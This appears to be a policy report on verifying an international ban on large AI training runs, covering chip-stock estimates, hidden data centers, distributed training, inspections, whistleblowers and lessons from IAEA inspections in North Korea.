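Averaging the three estimates works because one may be too high while another is too low, but it fails if all three depend on the same assumption. To express each estimate in H100-equivalents, analysts have to assume which types of chip the country has, and they may base that assumption on the same sales data every time. If the country has more new chips than they think, all three estimates will be too low.

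Suppose this shared assumption has a standard error of 8%, already included in the 10%, 15% and 25%. Averaging reduces the rest of the error but not the 8%. The best weighted average then has a standard error of 9.6% instead of 7.9%, and the detectable quantity is about 315,000, only slightly better than the 330,000 from the chip balance alone.

If an inspecting party wrongly treated the errors as independent, it would leave the alarm line at 130,000, and its rates of false alarms and of missed violations at 260,000 would both be about 9% instead of 5%. Confirming the chip types would help much more than adding a fourth estimate with the same assumption. If confirming them removed the shared error completely, the detectable quantity would fall to about 174,000.

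The standard error also describes honest mistakes, but a host government can deliberately mislead the inspecting party. For example, it could put new chips in an old building to keep the error in its favor. Repeating the estimate every year wouldn't help much, because most of the data and assumptions would be the same.

Epoch AI accounted for shared errors when it estimated chip smuggling into China. It divided 2025 into periods before, during and after a US ban on H20 chip sales. If each period had only its own random error, high and low values would have partly canceled out, and the year's total would have looked too certain. Epoch AI therefore added a random error common to all three periods, large enough to make 2025 as uncertain as 2024.

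Real estimates also tend to be lopsided, not bell-shaped. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and its 90% range extends 370,000 below the median and 940,000 above it. A bell curve with the same median and range width would give almost a 5% chance that smugglers had brought in fewer than zero chips. The estimate is lopsided because the analysts multiply several uncertain numbers.

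When analysts average skewed estimates, the combined median can land closer to the higher estimate even if the lower one gets more weight. Epoch AI combined two estimates with medians of 530,000 and 700,000, giving more weight to the lower one. The combined median was 660,000, above the midpoint of 615,000, because a few very high values in either set pull the averages up.

If errors in the invented country's estimates were multiplicative, an estimate would be as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.1 as too low by the same factor. The detectable quantity with all three estimates combined would then rise from 260,000 to about 300,000. The resulting skew matters more for poor estimates. With the site count alone, the detectable quantity would rise from 820,000 to about 1.3 million, more than the whole declared stock.

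The assumed standard errors are also optimistic. ChinaTalk's ranges for China's legal imports, domestic production and smuggled chips imply a standard error of about 21% for the total, if the three errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The detectable quantity would then be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of the estimated stock. If China left 320,000 chips out of its declaration, enough for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, a balance with that standard error would raise an alarm only about a fifth of the time.

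### From a total to a number of sites

A chip balance limits how many chips a country can hide in total, while satellite images limit how many it can hide in one place. A government hiding a large stock must therefore spread it over many sites, any of which might be discovered.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that analysts can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody disguises them. If every hidden site has to stay below that size, 260,000 H100-equivalents need at least 26 sites. The chance that all of them stay hidden for a year is:

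**(1 − yearly chance of discovery per site) ^ number of sites**

If each site has a 5% chance of discovery per year, the chance that none is found is 0.95^26, or about 26%. If each site's chance is 10%, this falls to about 6%. A search that would probably miss any particular site can therefore still be likely to find at least one.

The 5% and 10% are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often searches find hidden data centers. The formula also assumes that the sites are discovered independently, which is unlikely. If one company builds all 26 with the same good disguise, they may all stay hidden or all be discovered together. In the extreme case, using the 5% figure, the chance that they all stay hidden would be 95% instead of 26%. But one builder's testimony or one set of invoices could also reveal the entire program.

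The limit of 10,000 chips applies to undisguised sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out disguised sites with 100,000. A government could fit its 260,000 chips in three sites of that size. If each site had a 5% chance of being discovered within a year, the chance that all three stayed hidden for that year would be 86%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 73%.

Computing power per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If 10 MW is the real limit of detection, a site just under it could hold 25,600 H100-equivalents after two years, up from 10,000. The government could then divide its 260,000 H100-equivalents among 11 sites. If each site had a 5% chance of being found, the chance that all 11 stayed hidden would be 57%.

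### Training across scattered sites

Dividing the chips among many sites only helps a government if the chips can still work on the same model. In an ordinary cluster, chips exchange results at every training step over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps. The sites then send one another compressed summaries of their changes, average the changes, and continue from the result.

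In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used published experiments to build a simulator of distributed training. Rahman assumed that each site has a 100-megabit internet connection, can train for up to two years, and stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which the treaty text by Scher and colleagues would require registration.

The simulator accounts for two losses. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the operator has to train a small one for longer than is efficient. The table gives some of Rahman's cheapest configurations. Its third column includes only the first loss, which comes from scattering the chips, and its fourth includes both.

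| Sites | Share of computing left after scattering | Equivalent training in one cluster (FLOP) | Equivalent after allowing for the small model (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 7 | 60% | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 34 | 37% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 101 | 26% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
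| 4,706 | 39% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

In the last row, pairs of sites share one copy of the model, which reduces the loss from averaging. At 10^25 FLOP, the scattered sites cost about three times as much as a single cluster. A private company might find that too expensive, but a government determined to break a treaty probably wouldn't.

Scattered training is thus a serious problem for a ban at 10^25 but much less of one for a ban at 10^26 or above. If each of these small sites has only a 0.1% chance of discovery per year, the probability that all 34 sites stay hidden for two years is 93%. For the 4,706 sites, it is less than one in 10,000. The 34 sites contain 544 chips in total, so a national chip balance would not reveal them either.

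The evidence for these results comes from much smaller experiments. The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. Rahman fitted the main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the row with 4,706 sites extrapolates far beyond the data. But Covenant-72B compressed its exchanges far more than the simulator had originally assumed, with almost no loss of quality.

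The method is still improving. Rahman notes that the version in Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) keeps working when some hardware fails and allows different types of chip in the same run. Mixing chip types would help a government that has both smuggled and domestic chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that if such progress continues, inspectors could within a decade lose the ability to detect leading training runs physically.

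The invented country's 26 sites would be far larger than Rahman's. If about 40% of their computing power were effective, in line with the table, their 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as good as one trained with about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a single cluster. The loss might be smaller, because larger sites can hold larger models and Rahman expects the copies of a larger model to drift apart less. A treaty that counts operations would still count all 8.1 × 10^26.

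Internet traffic is unlikely to reveal that the sites are linked. The training needs less than 40 megabits per second, about the average upload speed in China, and encryption hides the contents. With connections of only 10 megabits per second, a run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would need 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion of hardware, but an operator with hundreds of thousands of dollars of chips at each site can easily pay for faster internet.

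The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, proposes a different remedy in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Without this rule, an operator could use 50 older A100s per site, which do about as much arithmetic as 16 H100s but have three times the memory. MIRI estimates that the rule would nearly double the cost of a secret run on the scale of today's leading models and require five times as many sites. If the factor of five also applied to the run with 34 sites, the chance that all the sites stayed hidden for two years would fall from 93% to 71%.

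At the strictest threshold, a government could keep all its chips at one site. In August 2026 Marin, an open AI project that began at Stanford University and publishes all its work, started training a model with 535 billion parameters. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 racks of Nvidia GB200s. Each rack has 72 chips, so the equipment is equal to about 2,000 H100s and uses roughly 1.7 MW. The planned run would exceed the proposed ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP with hardware that would fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

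### Long runs and yearly checks

The IAEA reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year, as Krawec describes. A leading training run can be much shorter. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expects Marin's to take about three months. If a 90-day run starts on a random date, a yearly check has about a one-in-four chance of falling within it. A government that knows the date of the check can start the run the day after and finish about nine months before the next one.

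The IAEA bases its timing for nuclear checks on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Its standard goal is to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI treaty could similarly require monthly checks for training runs that take three months. Krawec notes that states can already volunteer some nuclear reports monthly or quarterly. But more frequent declarations would not be enough unless independent evidence arrived just as often.

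A late check can still help. The hidden chips exist before and after the training run, so a yearly chip balance may reveal them while the government is still collecting them. But once training is finished, the government can copy the model to other computers, and shutting down the sites will not remove it.

The chance that a search finds a site also depends on how long the site exists. If each site has a 5% chance of being discovered per year, the chance that all 26 stay hidden is 26% over one year but 72% over 90 days. Rahman argues that whistleblowers, inspections and financial investigations make long runs riskier, which pushes governments toward short ones. But a short run needs more chips and more sites.

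A training run is also only worth continuing for a limited time. If chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake a run already in progress. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI to put the limit at about four and a half months at today's rate of progress. Under a treaty that slowed progress, it could be about 740 days, or two years.

The table compares three ways to reach 10^27 FLOP in the invented country. It assumes sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a 5% chance of discovery per site per year, and no loss from scattering the chips. The last column assumes that the chip estimates and the site search fail independently.

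| Length of run | Hidden H100-equivalents | Sites | Chance of an alarm from the combined estimate | Chance that no site comes to light during the run | Chance of escaping both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 320,000 | 32 | 99% | 67% | Under 1% |
| 1 year | 79,000 | 8 | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| 740 days | 39,000 | 4 | 13% | 66% | 58% |

The site search is equally effective against all three plans, because running fewer sites for longer gives the same total exposure. The chip estimates are less effective against the longer plans, which favors a patient government. Construction time would add to that advantage. If each site also spent a year under construction with the same risk of discovery, the chance that no site was found would fall to 13% for the 90-day run but only to 54% for the longest one. Scattering losses would also be smaller with four sites than with 32.

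### The undetected margin

The *undetected margin* is the amount of computing a government could hide without the checks reliably detecting it. With outside signals only, the invented country's margin is 260,000 H100-equivalents at undeclared sites. Outside measurements also would not reveal false labels on work at declared sites, so unless a staff member reported it, the government could in principle use all one million declared chips for forbidden training.

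Few researchers have published comparable estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made one for Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. It estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. A comment under *additional research for plan a* quotes this estimate, which is an 80% range and assumes that both sides act competently. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

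The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of them. Its upper end is close to the invented country's margin, partly by coincidence, since the two calculations use different methods. Plan A is set in a future with far more chips, so the same percentages would represent more hidden computing. Likewise, if the invented country's stock doubled and the percentage errors stayed the same, its margin would double to 520,000, but the training threshold would not change.

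Chip tracking stops the margin from growing with the stock. Suppose a registry began when the country had only 200,000 H100-equivalents and has tracked every new chip since. The 7.9% error then applies only to the older chips, and the margin is about 52,000. At the current growth rate of chip sales, a stock could increase fivefold in about 21 months. However, tracking would not have reduced the margin on the registry's first day.

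On-site access mainly helps with the declared chips. If inspectors can take trustworthy memory snapshots from 1,000 randomly chosen chips while a hidden job is running on 3,000 of the million declared chips, they have a 95% chance of sampling at least one chip from that job. Those 3,000 chips could perform about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, just under a ban at 10^25. To enforce a ban at 10^24 with the same confidence, inspectors would have to sample about 9,400 chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) expect that the necessary technology could be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That technology would include special verification hardware in data centers and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks.

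| Checks | Chips that could stay hidden at undeclared sites | FLOP on hidden chips in 90 days | FLOP on hidden chips in a year | FLOP on mislabeled declared chips in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside signals only | 260,000 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^27 | Up to 3.1 × 10^27 |
| With chip tracking | 52,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^26 | Up to 3.1 × 10^27 |
| With chip tracking and on-site access | 52,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^24 |

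With chip tracking and on-site access, the inspecting party could be reasonably confident that nobody in the country had exceeded 10^27 FLOP within a year. None of the three sets of checks would be enough to verify a ban at 10^25 FLOP, because 52,000 hidden chips could reach it in less than six days. Those chips would also be harder to find than the original 260,000. They would fit in six sites with fewer than 10,000 chips each, and if each site had a 5% chance of being discovered within a year, there would be a 74% chance that all six stayed hidden for that year.

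## What to do when the declaration and the evidence disagree

Suppose the invented country again declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, but the inspecting party's combined estimate is 1,180,000. Analysts have also found an undeclared building with 40 MW of cooling equipment, enough for roughly 22,000 to 39,000 of the 180,000 difference. When few governments cheat, about half of such alarms are false, so the inspecting party has reason to investigate but too little evidence to accuse the country.

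### From a mismatch to an inspection

An investigation can go through six steps, starting with those that do the least damage if the government is honest. The fifth is a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a site that the inspecting party chooses because it suspects a violation.

| Step | What an honest government could show | What a refusal proves |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the estimate | Nothing yet, because it need not know about the mismatch | Does not apply |
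| Ask for an explanation | Where the chips went and what the building is for | That it missed a deadline, if the treaty sets one |
| Request specific records | Serial numbers, customs papers and disposal records that match foreign copies | Little, because the records may be secret or lost |
| Interview staff | Matching accounts from people with different jobs | Little if a witness declines, more if the government forbids the interview |
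| Demand a challenge inspection | The inside of the building | A breach, if the treaty gives a right of access, but not a forbidden training run |
| Decide | Anything it has held back so far | Only that the doubt will remain |

Rechecking comes first because honest analysts make large mistakes. Epoch AI's error about Oracle's chips, for example, added a million H100-equivalents to the estimated world total. In the example, analysts might find that 60,000 of the chips are in a warehouse outside the country's customs border. The excess would then be 120,000, just below the alarm line of about 130,000, though the building would still need an explanation.

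The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make a government acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a clarification. Baker and colleagues point to another arms control practice, a permanent commission in which experts from both sides settle technical misunderstandings before they become political disputes.

The inspecting party has to decide how much to reveal when it asks the government about a discrepancy. If it shows its satellite image of the building, an honest government can answer precisely, but a dishonest one learns what to disguise. Asking for a list of all large cooling installations in the province would reveal less.

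Requests for records work best when the inspecting party can check the answers. It could pick 30 serial numbers at random from foreign sellers' lists and ask where those chips are now. In the example, about 15% of the chips are missing. If the lists cover them, the sample would almost certainly include at least one missing chip.

The inspecting party should ask the government to preserve evidence, because an operator can delete logs and model weights in minutes. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting party demand that some or all of the country's AI clusters shut down during the investigation. That would stop any violation at declared sites, but turning off 10,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $14 million in lost rent at $2 per chip-hour. The inspecting party could offer to pay if its suspicion turned out to be wrong.

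### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA went through most of these steps with North Korea. The country joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late. It declared its nuclear material that May. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) reports that North Korea showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium. North Korea said this was all it had ever separated from the fuel of its 5 MW reactor, in a single operation in 1990.

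Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves radioactive waste, and the two should match because they come from the same fuel. Inspectors sampled both and had found by July 1992 that they did not match. The composition of the waste implied undeclared plutonium, and the composition of the plutonium implied waste the inspectors had not seen. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, compared the two to gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The analyses also indicated several separation operations instead of one, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

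The missing waste was the better thing to look for. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. (A secret AI model is similar, since its weights fit on a few disks but the computers that trained it need a building.)

The United States gave the agency satellite images of two suspected waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear center. Agency officials had visited one in September 1992. Their hosts told them it was a one-story building, and they saw military equipment inside. Images taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Images of the other site from that autumn showed that earth covered what looked like a waste store, the road to it had disappeared, and someone had planted trees and shrubs. On the September trip, the officials also concluded that a third site had nothing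 to do with nuclear work.

The IAEA first asked informally to return and take samples, hoping that North Korea would find this easier to accept. North Korea replied that the sites were military. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). On February 9, 1993, Blix formally demanded a *special inspection*, which the agency had never demanded at an undeclared site. The agency's board saw the satellite images in a closed session and called access essential and urgent. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

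On April 1 the board found that North Korea was violating its inspection agreement and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It based the first finding on North Korea's refusal of access. The board did not state that North Korea had built a bomb or hidden a particular amount of plutonium. In May the Security Council merely invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

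North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but the access dispute continued. That autumn, the United Nations circulated an exchange in which North Korea's atomic energy minister complained that the IAEA was insisting on inspections alone and called the dispute political. The IAEA refused to let the scope of its inspections depend on progress in political talks, but its inspectors did no work in the country between September and December.

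In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history. That October, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. The agreement postponed inspection of the waste sites for an expected five to seven years. Fischer concludes that the United States had decided it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but could not accept further production.

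In a 1995 United Nations document, North Korea also offered innocent explanations. It blamed one mismatch on an IAEA calculation error and another on a solution from an earlier experiment that had ended up in the waste tank. Samples from the two sites could have helped test these explanations, but the IAEA never got them.

Estimates of the secret plutonium therefore continued to differ. The Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* reports that the US State Department estimated 6 to 8 kilograms, two American intelligence agencies estimated 8 to 9, and the highest foreign estimate went up to 24. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the estimates range from less than one bomb to three. In 1999 the IAEA still could not confirm the original declaration, and its *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reported that North Korea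 was disabling the agency's surveillance equipment.

The Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* (2005) still gave up to 10 kilograms as a disputed worst case. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. By then it had separated much more plutonium, and *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2013) put the total at 30 to 50 kilograms. That made the original discrepancy less important, but nobody outside North Korea has resolved it in the 34 years since inspectors found it.

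### Whistleblowers and interviews

The people who ran North Korea's separation plant knew how much plutonium it had produced. Data center staff would also know things that satellites could not show. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work as separate ways to get that information.

A host government may watch an employee's phone, computer and home, so even an encrypted message to inspectors could be dangerous. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspecting party secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not give a whistleblower away. Each employee could read the parts of the declaration about their own work, on a screen that neither side's representatives could see, and tell inspectors if something was wrong. An engineer who has never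 heard of a violation might still notice that the declared number of chips is too low.

The host government could leave the most knowledgeable people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the names with publications and social media profiles, and ask visitors about the work they supposedly do. These checks would be harder with a secret team whose members had never published anything.

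Governments keep such teams small to reduce the chance that someone reports a violation. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%. Careful vetting and fear of punishment would lower the chance further.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, and voids any contract terms that would silence them. But a government hiding a training run might break this rule too, so the draft also has member states offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents, and help them leave safely. American law has precedents in a 1949 act that let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act that offered up to 750 visas to scientists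 from the former Soviet Union.

Asylum works only for people who can leave the country, and a host government can hold passports or stop an employee's parents from leaving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests strong incentives as well as secure channels, and gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a model. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty's commentary warns that governments might see such payments as a way of hiring their citizens to defect.

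Rewards can also attract false witnesses. An Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States presented his account to the Security Council in February 2003. He later admitted he had invented it. But the defector who revealed Iraq's uranium enrichment in 1991 was telling the truth. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that someone else can confirm.

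Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors could separately ask an electrician, a purchasing manager and a programmer when the chips arrived at the undeclared building and what they were used for. If the three have rehearsed a false story, their answers may still conflict on details they did not prepare. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

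Scher would allow the witness's own government to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That protects witnesses from pressure by inspectors, but it also lets their government hear what they say. As a compromise, the inspectors and the government could agree on the permitted questions in advance, and the inspectors could then interview the witness in private. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the Security Council authorized inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad for interviews, but the war began before any such interview took place.

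### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can work without the host government's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. In North Korea, the IAEA's own inspectors found the mismatch between the declaration and the evidence, but American satellite images showed them where to look for the missing nuclear waste.

The Institute for Progress recommends that US agencies find out for themselves where foreign competitors have large numbers of chips and how they use them, by combining human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply chain records. Its reasons are that technology for checking declared data centers is useful only if there are no large undeclared ones, and that governments may want an agreement before that technology is ready.

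This recommendation is sensible even without a treaty, but other countries will find such intelligence hard to trust, because an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source. The draft treaty has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, so neither would have to accept the other's conclusions, but smaller countries would depend on what the two chose to share. Showing images to a closed meeting, as the IAEA did in 1993, is a reasonable compromise.

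### Bans on hiding and rights to inspect

A treaty can make concealment a violation in its own right. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same year. Each promised not to interfere with the other's *national technical means*, such as satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment. This ban did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Scher and colleagues include the same ban in their draft.

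North Korea would probably have violated a rule against deliberate concealment by covering a site with earth and trees, whatever lay beneath them. Under an AI treaty with such a rule, the inspecting party would have to prove only that a government had hidden something, not what the chips were doing, and it can sometimes photograph the concealment. Proving that the concealment was deliberate would be harder, because every data center has a roof and an operator may put walls around its chillers to reduce noise. A treaty could avoid some of these disputes by listing what must remain visible, such as cooling equipment and substations.

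The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the strongest precedent for challenge inspections. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No government has ever requested one. A government may fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return, or that the inspectors will find nothing. The first request will also seem a more serious accusation the longer governments go without making one.

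Routine visits would make a request to inspect a site less confrontational. The 2010 New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's declared sites up to 18 times a year, so a visit did not imply suspicion. An AI treaty could require a minimum number of short-notice visits every year, with some sites chosen at random.

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The government would have to open a site within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member state could watch it and search departing vehicles. This would probably stop the government from removing the chips, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s fills 1,250 eight-chip servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total. But the government would still have plenty of time to erase the software, so inspectors could learn much more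 about how many chips there were than about what they had been used for.

This procedure has a serious flaw. The draft requires the treaty's Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote to stop it. An AI treaty that copied that rule would need more council members, because with only two the accused country could not be outvoted.

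### Honest reasons for refusing

An honest government may have a lot to lose from an inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that someone checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites are used for national security work and how a leading developer organizes its training. The government also has to consider what better AI systems might later infer from the same data.

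Daley describes a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes separating information about compliance from all other information and letting the inspected side check what leaves the building. Nobody has shown that this works for large AI clusters when the adversary is a state.

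The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. An AI treaty could not simply copy this, because inspectors would be there to check the computers. But inspectors could count the servers without seeing any screens, and leave sealed power meters behind.

In 1993 the IAEA insisted that military equipment did not exempt a site from inspection, but offered to discuss arrangements that would protect legitimate secrets. A government that rejects an inspection but proposes a workable alternative gives much less reason for suspicion than one that rejects everything.

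### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from science.

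To illustrate the difference, suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur each year, one is a secret test, and inspectors choose their sites at random. Three inspections have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14% chance. If five of the tremors are tests, the chances of finding at least one are 28% and 55%. Seven inspections are clearly better, but no calculation can show that 55% is enough and 28% is not. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

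The decision about a suspected AI violation has the same political element. Let *p* be the probability that the government is cheating. Acting against an honest government has one cost, and failing to act against a cheating one has another. Acting is better on average when:

**p > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)**

If an unchecked violation and a false accusation would be equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of a violation. Someone who thinks an unchecked violation would be nine times as bad should act at 10%. Scher and colleagues, who fear human extinction, would therefore act on much weaker evidence than a government that mainly fears a trade war, even if both agreed on every measurement. The threshold also depends on the action, since an extra inspection does little harm to an honest government and sanctions do a great deal.

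Refusals can raise *p*, the probability that the government is cheating, but analysts should not treat two refusals as separate evidence if both have the same cause. Suppose *p* is 50% after the alarm, and that cheating governments refuse an inspection 80% of the time and honest ones 20%. A refusal raises *p* to 80%. If the government then refuses to release the building's records, treating the second refusal as independent evidence with the same rates would raise *p* to 94%. But if the building is a military site, an honest government would refuse both requests for the same reason, so the second refusal should barely change *p*.

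Iraq in 2003 is a warning against treating gaps in the evidence as proof of guilt. It had made chemical and biological weapons before 1991 and could not document what had happened to all of them. Blix, who by then led the UN inspectors looking for these weapons, told the Security Council that many items were unaccounted for but that this did not mean they existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search the country, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

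A government that scrapped 100,000 old AI chips without keeping records would have trouble accounting for them. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what a government can reasonably be expected to show. It can open a building that is still standing, but it may be unable to prove what happened to every chip it bought before the treaty.

Demanding near-certainty before acting has the opposite danger, because it rewards stalling. The IAEA took about seven months after the first mismatch to formally demand a special inspection, and two more to find North Korea in violation. A government could complete three 90-day training runs one after another in those nine months. Daley points out that once a developer has trained and copied a forbidden model, discovering the run comes too late to serve as a warning.

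A treaty can penalize delay without finding that a government broke any other rule, as the US law on Chinese audits did when it counted each year without full access toward a trading ban. An AI treaty would have to count in days or weeks. After one missed deadline, the inspecting party could automatically get more visits to declared sites, and after a second, other members could stop selling the country chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a government cannot escape punishment by committing many small violations, none of which is certain.

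In the example, inspectors following these rules would check the building first. If they find a bitcoin mine there, the site is no longer suspect, but the country still has 180,000 H100-equivalents too many. If the government doesn't let them in, the inspecting party can record a breach of the access rules within days and increase its monitoring while it keeps looking for the chips.
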